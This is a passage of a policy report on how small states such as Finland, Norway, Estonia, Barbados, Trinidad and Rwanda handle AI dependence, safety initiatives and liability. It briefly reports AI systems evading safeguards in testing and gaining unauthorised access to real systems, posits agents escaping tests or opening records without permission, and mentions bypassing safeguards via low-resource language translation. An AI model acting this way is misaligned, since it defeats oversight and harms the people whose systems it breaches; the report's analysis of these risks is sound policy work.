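Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed in Copenhagen on 6 November 2026 that their region had become too reliant on a few providers of critical digital services. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that they want to cooperate more closely on buying cloud connections and protecting undersea cables. Cables matter for AI because a ministry needs a working connection to any model it uses in a foreign data centre. In December 2024 a ship damaged a power cable and several data cables in the Gulf of Finland. Traffic took other routes, but an attacker who cut many cables at once could leave Estonia with much slower access.

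Finland has assessed the security effects of AI most directly. Its foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, set up a group of Finnish and foreign experts in 2026. According to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs announcement *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*, she thought people had often discussed AI's effects on work but had neglected its effects on the balance of power and state sovereignty. The group gave her its report on 30 November, as the ministry announced in *Asiantuntijaryhmä luovutti ulkoministeri Valtoselle raporttinsa Suomen aseman vahvistamiseksi tekoälyn aikakaudella* (2026).

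The experts made ten recommendations, including that Finland build hardened data centres, possibly underground, and approve 50 building sites in advance, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Expert group urges Finland to build hardened data centres* (2026). Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf make hardened data centres seem less extravagant than they would have a year earlier, and Finland already has a large network of civil defence shelters cut into rock. Advance approval would reduce delays, and AI companies will pay more for a site they can open sooner.

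The group's chair, Patrik Gayer, has a stake in some of these questions because he is a vice president of NestAI, a Finnish company that develops AI for defence. Its other members included Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and academics with no obvious stake in data centres. The recommendations do not bind the government, which has six months to decide which to adopt. Finland votes for a new parliament in April 2027, so a different government may make the decision.

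Other Finnish assessments have been more critical of the country's present position. In August, *Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta* (Jarmala, 2026) reported that researchers had found many critical digital services depend on private and often foreign companies, and had warned that risk management was not keeping up. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo commissioned a separate report on AI in public administration from the business executive Arto Tenhunen. It criticised Finland's AI policy and its data centre investments, according to Demokraatti's *HS* (2026). The prime minister's office received the report in October but had not published it by 11 November. An official there said it was not finished and denied that the office had shelved it.

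Finland's foreign ministry also began a trial in October of UMAI, an AI assistant for nationally classified information (Demokraatti, *Ulkoministeriö otti koekäyttöön tekoälyavustajan*, 2026). The ministry is the pilot user for a secure platform that the whole government could share. A diplomat could use UMAI to summarise classified cables without sending them to a commercial chatbot. Besides keeping documents safe, UMAI will protect Finland against losing access to AI only if Finns control the machines and have their own copy of the model.

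Maksim Jenihhin, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech), warned in the university's collection that reliance on foreign chips could quickly become dangerous in a crisis. He recommended open language models and open chip designs. Estonia could run an open model today, but it would still need a foreign factory to make chips from an open design. His colleague Rain Ottis said that an AI system for crisis response needs rigorous testing in exercises before use, and that a person must make the final decision.

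### Norwegian power and Estonian digital services

Norway has the electricity that AI companies need. Nearly all of it comes from water and wind, and it is especially cheap in the north because the grid cannot carry all of it south. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced plans for a data centre near Narvik with 100,000 Nvidia chips and a first stage of 230 megawatts. Running at full power all year, the first stage would use about 2 terawatt-hours, or 1.3% of the roughly 155 that Norway generates annually.

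Norway would earn rent, taxes and some construction work from such a site, but data centres employ few people once they are running. The electricity could instead go to aluminium plants or other industries that employ more people per megawatt. Hosting the site also would not give the Norwegian state its own AI model. Norway's public supercomputer, Olivia, has 304 AI chips, less than 1/300 of the number planned at Narvik.

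Norway is also exposed through its sovereign wealth fund of about $2 trillion, which owns large stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and other American technology companies. If a fall in AI shares reduced the fund by 10%, Norway would lose about $200 billion, or $36,000 per person. Under the country's budget rule, the government can spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, so its long-run spending would fall by about $6 billion a year. The gains in good years are just as large. No measure of jobs exposed to AI includes these gains or losses.

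Estonia is exposed through its digital public services. Estonians use a digital identity to sign contracts, file taxes, see medical records and vote. This saves a small administration much work, but one flaw can affect almost everyone. In 2017 researchers found a weakness in a foreign-made chip used in about 760,000 Estonian identity cards, a number equal to more than half the population. The government suspended the cards' certificates until their owners updated them. AI that finds such flaws faster could help Estonia or its attackers, depending on who uses it first.

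Estonia also keeps copies of its most important databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, under Estonian jurisdiction, so that the state could keep working if Russia occupied its territory. It could store the weights of an open model there too, but not those of a closed American model, because it has no copy of them.

In September 2025 Estonia began giving upper secondary pupils access to AI through the TI-Hüpe (AI Leap) programme. The first year was to cover 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers, and the organisers planned to add 38,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers in the second. Pupils use a version of ChatGPT made for education. If OpenAI stopped serving Estonia, schools could switch to another chatbot and would lose little except some lesson plans. The larger risk is that pupils rely on the model instead of thinking for themselves. The programme trains teachers first to prevent this, but it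 is too early to know how well that works.

Finland's debate about the economic side of AI has been harsher in tone. According to Vänttilä (2026), in *Varoitus diplomaateille*, Valtonen argued in August that Finns would have to forget talk of evening out incomes if they wanted to keep up with AI. Katzenstein's theory predicts the opposite, that small open economies will compensate people who lose from change. One minister's remark is not a policy, and Finland still has a generous welfare state, but the remark suggests that such compensation is now being questioned.

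### What prompted the call

The same August article reported a warning to Finnish diplomats that AI could cause widespread destruction, by accident or in the wrong hands. Four weeks later, on 21 September, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched their call, just before the leaders' week at the UN General Assembly.

The signatories said they acted when they did because capable AI systems had recently evaded safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The heads of several large AI companies had called for slower development in the preceding weeks, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. The Finnish president's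 announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), also cites the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity.

Støre said the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb said countries could compete, co-operate or take a third course, and that co-operation was right. Neither leader asked for a pause. The third course is to withdraw in the Finnish announcement and to slow development in the Norwegian one, so the Norwegian version makes Stubb sound less sympathetic to a slowdown.

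### What the signatories ask for

In the first of three requests, the signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before a model is deployed and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. An evaluator who can only chat with the finished product may miss what the model does with its safeguards off or with better tools.

The signatories ask companies for mandatory tests, which is odd because only a government can make a company's promise to test its models binding. They do not say which government should do this, or whether "deployment" includes use inside the company. If deployment means only public release, a developer could let a new model write code and run experiments for months before any outsider examined it.

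The second request is for governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Suppose an AI agent at a Finnish hospital opens records it has no permission to access. If Finland reported this promptly, the Estonian tax authority could restrict the same model's permissions that day. Small states would gain from sharing reports because each sees only a few incidents, and they could start without the United States or China. It would be hard to persuade organisations to report embarrassing failures, and to share details without giving attackers instructions.

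The signatories also want every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Without that, mandatory testing could leave most small states relying on certificates from a few rich countries. Norway's exchange with the UK AI Security Institute is one way to gain evaluation skills, although few countries will get such a close partnership.

The last request is for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". In practice that would involve four steps:

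1. Governments agree on a threshold, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without help.
2. Somebody tests new models against it.
3. The institution checks the result.
4. It calls a meeting of states.

The UK institute's finding that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated network would be an obvious topic for such a meeting. The first and third steps are likely to be the hardest. A threshold based on training compute is easy to measure but misses capable models trained with less compute. Basing the threshold on ability instead requires good tests, which soon become too easy for new models. Verification would need the developer's co-operation and probably its government's.

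The signatories do not say what states would do once they met. The institution as described could not stop a release, but a meeting would at least give Norway or Estonia early notice and a chance to object. According to NRK's summary, which came from the news agency NTB, the institution would summon states that cross the limits. That would be a much stronger power than the one described in the English text.

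The signatories say little about war. They want AI to follow international law but mention neither autonomous weapons nor military testing, which makes the call easier for states near Russia to support. A drone's small recognition model is far below the frontier, so the proposed tests would hardly affect it. The tests could conflict with NATO's needs if it urgently wanted a new frontier model that evaluators had not finished testing.

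The call would not have prevented the June withdrawal either. It was meant to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but none of its three requests would require a producer state to consult its allies before cutting off their access.

### Who signed, and what has followed

The list published by Finland's president has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission (the president and prime minister of Finland both signed). Ten of the countries have fewer than ten million people: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. Only Estonia and Iceland are under the stricter limit of 1.5 million. Five of the 20 countries share a land border with Russia.

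Eleven of the first signatories were European, not counting Türkiye. None came from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. France, the United Kingdom and Sweden did not sign at the launch. Sweden had held an election eight days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Countries supporting the call |
|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 |
| 22 September | 21 |
| 25 September | 26 |
| Late November | 32 |

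The first two totals exclude the Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the figure for 22 September, and *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) gives the one for 25 September. The call gained six countries in its first four days and six more in the next two months. The early growth was probably faster partly because leaders could recruit each other in person at the General Assembly. Thirty-two countries are about a sixth of the UN's membership.

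The second request has made the most progress. Singapore proposed its incident-reporting pilot at the signatories' online meeting in October. In Paris on 9 November, Finland joined other governments and several large AI companies in pledging to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something serious goes wrong (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). They called building safe and widely available AI a "common responsibility" in their declaration, which Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Participants at the November summit in Barbados also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

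Stubb wants UN members to start work on the international institution. Norway will chair Nordic and Baltic co-operation on digital policy in 2027, and its digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, has made the safety of frontier models the main priority. The forum has only eight countries, but it could test a shared reporting system much sooner than the UN could negotiate one.

### Pax Silica and the agreement with Canada

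Norway and Finland also belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical raw materials. Norway's ambassador in Washington signed on 6 May 2026. The trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, explained the decision mainly in terms of market access, saying it might give Norwegian companies a better place in advanced supply chains. *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), from Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, lists fourteen members. Five of them were among the call's first signatories: Norway, Finland, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The list does not include Estonia.

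Norway can offer the group quartz processing and a large deposit of rare earths that is not yet being mined. A plant at Drag, in the north, purifies quartz from North Carolina for the crucibles in which manufacturers grow silicon crystals for chips.

The two memberships can seem contradictory, because Pax Silica helps the United States and its partners build AI faster, while the call seeks to keep the pace under human control. The American government has also opposed the kind of institution the call proposes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

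The two memberships are compatible as long as one concerns supplies and the other concerns rules. A country can help make chips and still want safety tests for the models that run on them, much as Norway sells oil and supports climate agreements. Many people see hypocrisy in both cases, but Norway would probably have less influence in Washington if it stayed out of Pax Silica. The memberships could conflict if an international institution recommended delaying an American model and the United States asked its Pax Silica partners to ignore the recommendation.

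So far Pax Silica has not given Norway secure access to models. The American order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came five weeks after Norway joined, and it made no exception for Norwegians or Finns. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, so its members had no formal reason to expect an exemption. Still, the order suggests that joining one American initiative brings few benefits in another area.

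At the AI summit in India in February 2026, ministers from Norway and Canada agreed to explore working together on frontier models, access to compute and Norway's possible entry into the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign technology. A sceptic could say that Norway wants restraints on other countries' models while it considers building its own.

The call does not include a halt to building frontier models, however, and any Canadian-Norwegian model would have to meet the same standards. According to the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, safety and responsibility would be founding design principles. A partnership would also give Norway engineers with experience building such models, which would make them better evaluators. So far the ministers have agreed only to explore the idea. Norway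 has the money and electricity, and Canada has a developer in Cohere, but neither country has trained a model at today's frontier.

### What an appeal can change

The call has no means of enforcement, and neither the United States nor China signed it at the launch. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) raised this criticism the next day. The signatories host none of the leading developers, so they cannot inspect a training run or order a test on their own territory.

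An interviewer on NRK asked Micaelsen what such an appeal changes. He conceded the question was fair but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool available. He argued that a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier, while the consequences are global. His argument explains well why Norway tries, but it gives no reason to expect the appeal to succeed.

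Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, whose law already requires developers of the most capable models sold there to evaluate them and report serious incidents. An American company that wants European customers has to comply even if the US government signs no agreement. The call could help by spreading these existing requirements to other countries, at least those with large enough markets. However, EU law would not cover a model that a developer uses only at its own offices in California.

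Support for voluntary declarations can also shrink. Gupta notes that only 35 countries endorsed the February 2026 declaration on responsible military AI, whereas roughly 60 had signed each of its two predecessors. The Norwegian-Finnish call, however, has grown since its launch. Another criticism, which NRK has also covered, is that predictions of catastrophe benefit AI companies by making their products seem more powerful. This justifies discounting executives' warnings somewhat, but the signatories also cited incidents that had already happened, and an evaluator with proper access could check whether the companies' claims were exaggerated or understated.

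## Barbados and other small islands: little capacity to test, respond or refuse

None of the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call came from the Caribbean or the Pacific islands, but two months later Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety with the United Nations. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and depends mainly on tourism and international business. It has very little AI computing power of its own, and if a foreign AI system failed or attacked there, few people on the island could work out what had happened.

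### What one attack can do

The clearest example of criminals disabling much of a small government is Costa Rica in 2022, although the country is not an island and has many times more people than Barbados. In April a ransomware group called Conti broke into the finance ministry's systems, apparently with stolen login details. Officials shut down the tax and customs systems to contain the damage, and exporters went back to paper forms. Conti demanded $10 million and later $20 million, which the government refused to pay. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president, and soon said 27 institutions had been affected. At the end of May a second group, Hive, attacked the public health service, which had to postpone tens of thousands of appointments.

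Business groups estimated losses of about $30 million a day, roughly a sixth of the country's daily output. The lasting cost was probably lower, because some trade was only delayed. Other governments helped with the recovery, and the United States gave $25 million for cyber defence the following year.

Smaller states have had similar emergencies. In November 2022 a cyberattack took most of the government offline for about a month in Vanuatu, a Pacific state with slightly more people than Barbados. Civil servants had to use private email accounts and paper while Australia helped rebuild the systems. In December 2022 a cyberattack on the main public hospital in Barbados forced staff back to paper records.

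These attackers didn't need frontier AI, but it could let a group like Conti attack several small governments at once. That would be hardest on places where one small team looks after many public systems, because the team can't restore the hospital's systems and the customs office's on the same day. Neighbours who would normally send help might also be dealing with attacks.

Barbados's financial regulators found no measurable evidence that AI currently poses a systemic risk to the financial system, but they want closer monitoring of how financial companies use it (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). This is less reassuring if nobody has been measuring AI use closely. The finding is also about the system as a whole, so it doesn't rule out serious harm to a single bank.

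### Buying services that nobody local can check

A government that can't build AI can still test the AI it buys, but testing takes people and local data. On the eve of the Barbados summit, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in a brief that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including Caribbean creoles. The panel recommends that countries test systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

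English is the official language of Barbados, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago, so a model that summarises government documents should work about as well there as in London. Local speech is harder to process. In Jamaican Creole, for example, the words for "can" and "can't" differ mainly in the vowel, so an emergency line using software that missed the difference could record "can't breathe" as "can breathe". The supplier's tests in American English wouldn't reveal the problem, and Jamaica is too small a market for most suppliers to look for it.

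Safeguards can also be weaker in these languages. Researchers have got models to answer dangerous requests by translating the requests into languages with little training text.

Islands also depend on the cables that connect them to foreign data centres. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut Tonga's only international cable for about five weeks. A clinic that relied on a model hosted abroad would have lost access to it throughout, just when it had the most patients. An open-weight model on a local machine would have kept working as long as the clinic had power.

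Economic exposure varies even among neighbours. Jamaica's call centres and back offices employ about 60,000 people, around 4% of its workers. Many of them answer questions for American companies, which could replace them with chatbots without Jamaica's consent. Barbados has fewer such jobs and depends more on how tourists choose where to go.

### A Caribbean position on autonomous weapons

In Port of Spain in September 2023, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), whose fifteen full members include Barbados, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago, adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons. CARICOM members called for a binding treaty to ban some of these weapons and regulate others, with meaningful human control over the use of force.

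Barbados and other small Caribbean islands have no arms industry to build autonomous weapons, and a foreign army is unlikely to use them against a Caribbean island. Gangs are a more plausible danger. Many of the region's illegal guns already come from the United States, and cheap drones that choose their own targets could arrive by the same routes. In Haiti, also a CARICOM member, a government task force began using explosive drones against gangs in 2025. People piloted those drones, but a small police force would have little defence if gangs acquired autonomous ones.

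The declaration is good evidence that Caribbean governments saw AI as a security problem before the recent alarm about frontier models. It shows less clearly how much priority they gave the problem, because a state without autonomous weapons gives up nothing by calling for a ban on them.

The 2018 Boe Declaration, the main security statement of the Pacific Islands Forum, names climate change as the greatest threat to the region and includes cybersecurity in a broad definition of security. It does not mention AI, but Pacific leaders wrote it four years before ChatGPT was released, so the omission is a poor guide to what they think now.

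### The Bridgetown summit

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety took place on 23 November 2026. Barbados has no AI industry that would make it an obvious host. The most likely reason it was chosen is its prime minister, Mia Mottley, who is unusually good at getting large countries to listen to small ones. Her 2022 Bridgetown Initiative, a plan to change how international lenders treat countries vulnerable to climate change, had already made the city's name familiar to finance ministries.

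The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, leaves office at the end of December. In September he warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)). According to Global Issues, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that month's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

The organisers expected about 150 participants, in person or online. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society took part, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. The UN had expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend the meeting. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sent video messages.

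The agenda excluded military uses of AI, which probably made it easier for the United States and China to take part. But this also left out autonomous weapons, the one AI danger on which CARICOM already had a common position. Guterres raised the subject anyway in a public conversation with Mottley, calling it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill.

#### What the Call to Action asks for

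The summit's *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity* urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported. Participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, and shared regional pools of AI chips. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly fund the pools to give every country a basic amount of computing power.

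A shared Caribbean pool of AI hardware would be affordable. The hardware to run one copy of a large open-weight model costs $2–3 million, so enough for ten copies would cost $20–30 million. Split equally among CARICOM's fifteen members, that is $1.3–2 million each, before staff, buildings and replacements. The pool would use about one megawatt of power, which would cost roughly $2.6 million a year in Barbados, where electricity costs about 30 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and less than $500,000 in Trinidad, which has cheap natural gas. Trinidad also lies south of the usual path of hurricanes.

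The machines would let the islands adapt open-weight models to creole languages and keep some services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. The members would have to agree on which government gets to use them first when several need them at once, for example after a regional cyberattack.

The UN had said before the summit that it planned no negotiated outcome, so the Call doesn't oblige anyone to pay for any of this. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne nevertheless thought the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

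#### The proposed UN framework

Guterres used the summit to ask UN members to start work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica lists its proposed elements:

- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that could not otherwise apply the framework

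The UN chief wants an AI risk management framework ready within a year and suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That is quick for the UN, though the proposal is fairly modest. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, rather than a treaty or regulation.

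A common test could help Barbados even if it had no legal force. Its officials could require the results from any company that wanted a government contract, without having to design the test themselves. Independent oversight is harder without a treaty, because evaluators need access that developers can refuse. The United States prefers lighter rules. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

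Guterres also argued that exposed countries should have a voice in decisions about AI (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of the subject before. His successor will have to find out whether those countries will insist on a framework for governing AI.

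### Could Barbados make a developer pay?

At the summit, an interviewer asked Mottley about an AI agent that breaks into a Barbadian bank. She agreed that the company that built it should pay for the damage. To collect any money, the bank would have to get through several stages:

1. **Trace the attack.** The bank must show which model carried it out. The best evidence may be in the developer's own logs.
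2. **Show who was responsible.** A criminal may have misused the model, or another company may have deployed the agent carelessly. The developer would be easiest to blame if its own agent had escaped during a test.
3. **Find a legal basis.** Under ordinary negligence law, the bank must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A law imposing strict liability would remove that step.
4. **Win in court and collect.** A Barbadian court can usually hear a claim over damage suffered in Barbados. If the developer has no assets there, the bank must then ask a court abroad, probably in the United States, to enforce the judgment. That court would check whether the developer had enough connection with Barbados for the trial to be fair.

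If the bank never bought the model, it has an advantage over the developer's customers because it never agreed to the usual terms that limit the developer's liability. Canadian and Trinidadian groups own most of the island's banks, and a large Canadian parent could afford a long lawsuit in California much more easily than a Barbadian credit union.

Barbados's Parliament could pass a strict liability law and require AI companies to carry insurance or keep money on the island. But the market is tiny. If 40% of the country's 190,000 working-age people used one developer's model and one in twenty of those users paid $20 a month, the developer would earn about $900,000 a year. If the law exposed it to a 1% annual chance of a $100 million claim, the average cost would be $1 million a year, so the developer would do better to leave.

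Leaving Barbados would not completely protect a developer from liability, because its agent can attack a bank in a country where the developer sells nothing. But leaving would make a judgment harder to enforce, and Barbadians would lose the service.

Compensation for oil spills is a useful precedent. Under treaties that began in 1969, tanker owners pay for pollution up to a limit without proof of fault, and large tankers must carry insurance. If the owner's money runs out, a fund financed by companies that receive oil can pay more. The system works even though the United States never joined, because tankers need to enter the ports of countries that did. A small island can therefore make a claim without suing a shipowner in a distant country.

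An AI agent doesn't need to dock anywhere, so the closest equivalent to port entry is access to a large market. In his message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. If the EU required developers to carry insurance that also covered victims elsewhere, Barbados might get most of what Mottley wants. But Barbados could not force the EU to include victims elsewhere, and European governments would have to accept higher prices for their own users.

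### Could it switch a model off?

Mottley also said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency, and that this should be "a condition of the sale". The term "kill switch" could refer to three different powers.

| What the government wants to stop | How it could do so | What would get through |
|---|---|---|
| Its own use of a model | Withdraw the model's passwords and permissions, and stop paying | Little, if the government knows every place it uses the model |
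| Everyone's use in Barbados | Order telecoms companies to block the service | Users with private network tools, and foreign apps built on the same model |
| An attack by an agent abroad | Ask the developer or its home government to stop the agent | Everything, until one of them acts |

Barbados could gain the power to stop using an AI model or supplier now. The simplest method is to send all government AI requests through one gateway that its own staff control, so that an official can block a model or switch supplier by changing one setting. Contracts would need to let the government suspend the service without penalty and get its data back in a usable form. They should also require the supplier to shut down any agent still working for the government.

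A developer has little reason to refuse these terms, because they cost it almost nothing. Small states have also obtained new contract terms before. When Barbados restructured its debt in 2018 and 2019, creditors accepted a clause that lets it suspend payments after a natural disaster. Grenada had obtained a similar clause in 2015, and since 2023 the World Bank has offered payment pauses to vulnerable small states. But creditors still get their money later, which made this an easier request than unlimited liability for cyberattacks would be.

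Barbados could obtain the power to switch off agents it buys, but this would not help the bank in Mottley's first example, because the agent attacking it might not be one Barbados bought. For that case, the government needs a phone number at the developer that someone answers at night, and a prior agreement about what evidence is enough to stop an agent.

If the hospital depends on a model, a Barbadian minister who switches the model off does the same damage Washington could do by withdrawing it. The government therefore needs a working replacement, or at least staff who can still do the job on paper, before it can credibly threaten to switch the model off.

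### Contracts before laws in Trinidad and Tobago

The UN Development Programme's (UNDP) *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) examines how governments with few specialists manage AI. It draws on eleven countries and territories, including Trinidad and Tobago, that took part in a UNDP programme on AI trust and safety. Participants in Trinidad and Tobago identified government purchasing rules as a way to govern AI before parliament passes a law. Officials can write their expectations into contracts and question suppliers before a system becomes part of government operations.

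Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. It could require the supplier to test the chatbot on several hundred recordings of Trinidadian callers and have local nurses check the answers. It could also require a way for patients to challenge a decision. These conditions are much easier to impose before the ministry dismisses the staff who answer the phone. UNDP makes the more general point that governments can't easily add trust to a system later.

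A government often buys through a local reseller, which has assets on the island and is easier to sue than a developer in California. The reseller may be too small to pay for a serious failure, so the contract should require insurance too.

Contracts don't cover the chatbots that citizens choose for themselves or the tools that attackers use. Although Trinidad and Tobago has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence, UNDP also found that several institutions there share responsibility for AI oversight, which makes coordination harder. UNDP's evidence comes from participants in its own programme, so it is useful for finding ideas but doesn't show that suppliers behave better under such contracts.

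Joint buying would give islands more influence. Small Eastern Caribbean states have bought medicines together since 1986 and pay less as a result. The same approach could work for AI, with one set of creole-language tests shared by all the buyers. A series of online meetings, described in UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Forum for Small Island Digital States* (2025), produced the idea of a network of regional AI laboratories. The meetings drew more than 1,200 registrations from over 20 countries between February and June 2025, which indicates plenty of interest. But a laboratory needs permanent staff, whom richer countries can easily recruit away.

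Jamaica's approach is more optimistic. Christopher Reckord, who chairs its national AI task force, argues that small size leaves a country vulnerable to global shocks but also lets it change course quickly. In *Building a Digital Society, from Vision to Implementation* (2025), published by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, he calls for small islands to become test beds for responsible AI and to export what they develop. The task force delivered a national AI policy in March 2025. Practical examples include a voice navigation prototype for people with impaired sight, built within 24 hours at a hackathon.

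Being a test bed can bring an island early access and some attention from developers, but it may also mean that Jamaicans discover the faults before anyone else does. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on whether Jamaica has enough testers to notice faults before they harm patients or taxpayers.

### Missed benefits or safety first

Some development economists think poorer countries have more to fear from missing AI's benefits. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development argues that many governments are too indebted to fund expensive AI industrial policies but can still gain by governing better and helping businesses use the technology. Microsoft's Smith told the summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety work but needed to spread more quickly in the Global South. Microsoft would profit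 from that spread, so his claim should be checked, but the company's interest doesn't make it wrong.

A rough calculation supports their side for ordinary risks. If AI raised Barbados's output by 1%, the gain would be about $75 million a year. An attack that cost a sixth of daily output for a month, as the Costa Rican business groups' estimate implies, would cost Barbados about $100 million. Even if that happened once every ten years, the average cost would be $10 million a year. The 1% gain is only an assumption, and AI could make attacks more frequent. But refusing AI would not stop criminals from using it against the island, so Barbados would still face most of the $10 million and get none of the gain.

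The calculation leaves out the dangers that worry Guterres most, such as developers losing control of a powerful model. He told the summit that models must not advance faster than people's ability to control their safety. The benefits of a hospital chatbot could not make up for such a catastrophe, but Barbados would not make one less likely by giving up the chatbot. The argument for putting safety first is therefore much stronger for companies building frontier models than for an island deciding whether to use existing ones.

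Barbados can get some benefits from AI without buying anything. For example, the American hurricane centre that issues forecasts for the region already uses AI weather models, which can improve the warnings Barbados receives. But using AI to improve schools or shorten hospital queues requires someone in Barbados to choose the system and train people to use it.

Mottley said that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and supervise AI systems can't protect its people. Her argument largely holds for systems that a government buys. For example, a nurse who checks whether a chatbot understands Bajan, the local creole, makes it both safer and more useful. The argument applies less to frontier models, because Barbados has no power to delay their release.

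The two aims can also compete for the same money. A ministry with $1 million could pay for either a pilot of AI tutors or backup systems to get the customs office working again after an attack. The customs backups should probably come first on an island that imports most of its food.

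## Rwanda: a low-income state that treats falling behind as the main risk

Rwanda has fourteen million people, which is over the Forum of Small States' population limit, but its economy is about a third the size of Estonia's. That makes it a small customer for AI companies, which probably explains why it works with Singapore and the Forum. Its government worries most about missing out on AI. "Africa cannot afford to be left behind," President Paul Kagame told an AI summit in Kigali in April 2025, according to *#TechHubChronicles* (2025), a newsletter from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation.

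### Few exposed jobs and few users

Rwanda's exposure score is low because roughly half of its workers farm, many of them mainly to feed their own families. A low score does not rule out economic harm, however. Advice by phone about a crop disease would not replace any of a farmer's tasks, but farmers elsewhere who get it will have larger harvests, and Rwandans without it will fall further behind.

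Microsoft estimates that only 7.2% of working-age Rwandans used AI in early 2026. Access and cost probably matter more than a lack of basic training. Only about a third of Rwandans use the internet, and a $20 monthly chatbot subscription would cost nearly a quarter of GDP per person. The ministry says its Digital Ambassadors have trained 3.2 million people and that digital literacy rose from 10% in 2017 to more than 75% in 2024. If the 2024 literacy figure and Microsoft's estimate are both right, about one in ten digitally literate Rwandans uses AI, compared with about one in three across the Global South, though the ministry may define literacy generously.

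Running AI inside the country is hard too. Rwanda's power stations can together generate less than 500 megawatts, under half of what a one-gigawatt AI site needs. Rwanda is also landlocked, so its internet traffic must cross neighbouring countries to reach an undersea cable.

Specialists are also scarce. allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026) describes columnist Carl Mabuka's search in Kigali for someone who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. Mabuka found two people, and neither had free time that year. This was only one search, but UNDP's *Policy Brief Assessment of Rwanda's potential in AI and innovation* (2026) also puts limited advanced talent first among the country's difficulties, ahead of computing costs, fragmented data and a shortage of finance.

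### The risks the government names

The published version of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy* (2023) sets out the country's problems in roughly this order:

1. Workers need new skills to stay competitive.
2. Start-ups and industry struggle to get compute.
3. Too little data is in digital form, and most of what exists is inaccessible.
4. The public may not accept AI unless regulators understand it.
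5. Few public bodies use AI, companies see it as risky, and start-ups lack finance.
6. AI systems may harm citizens.

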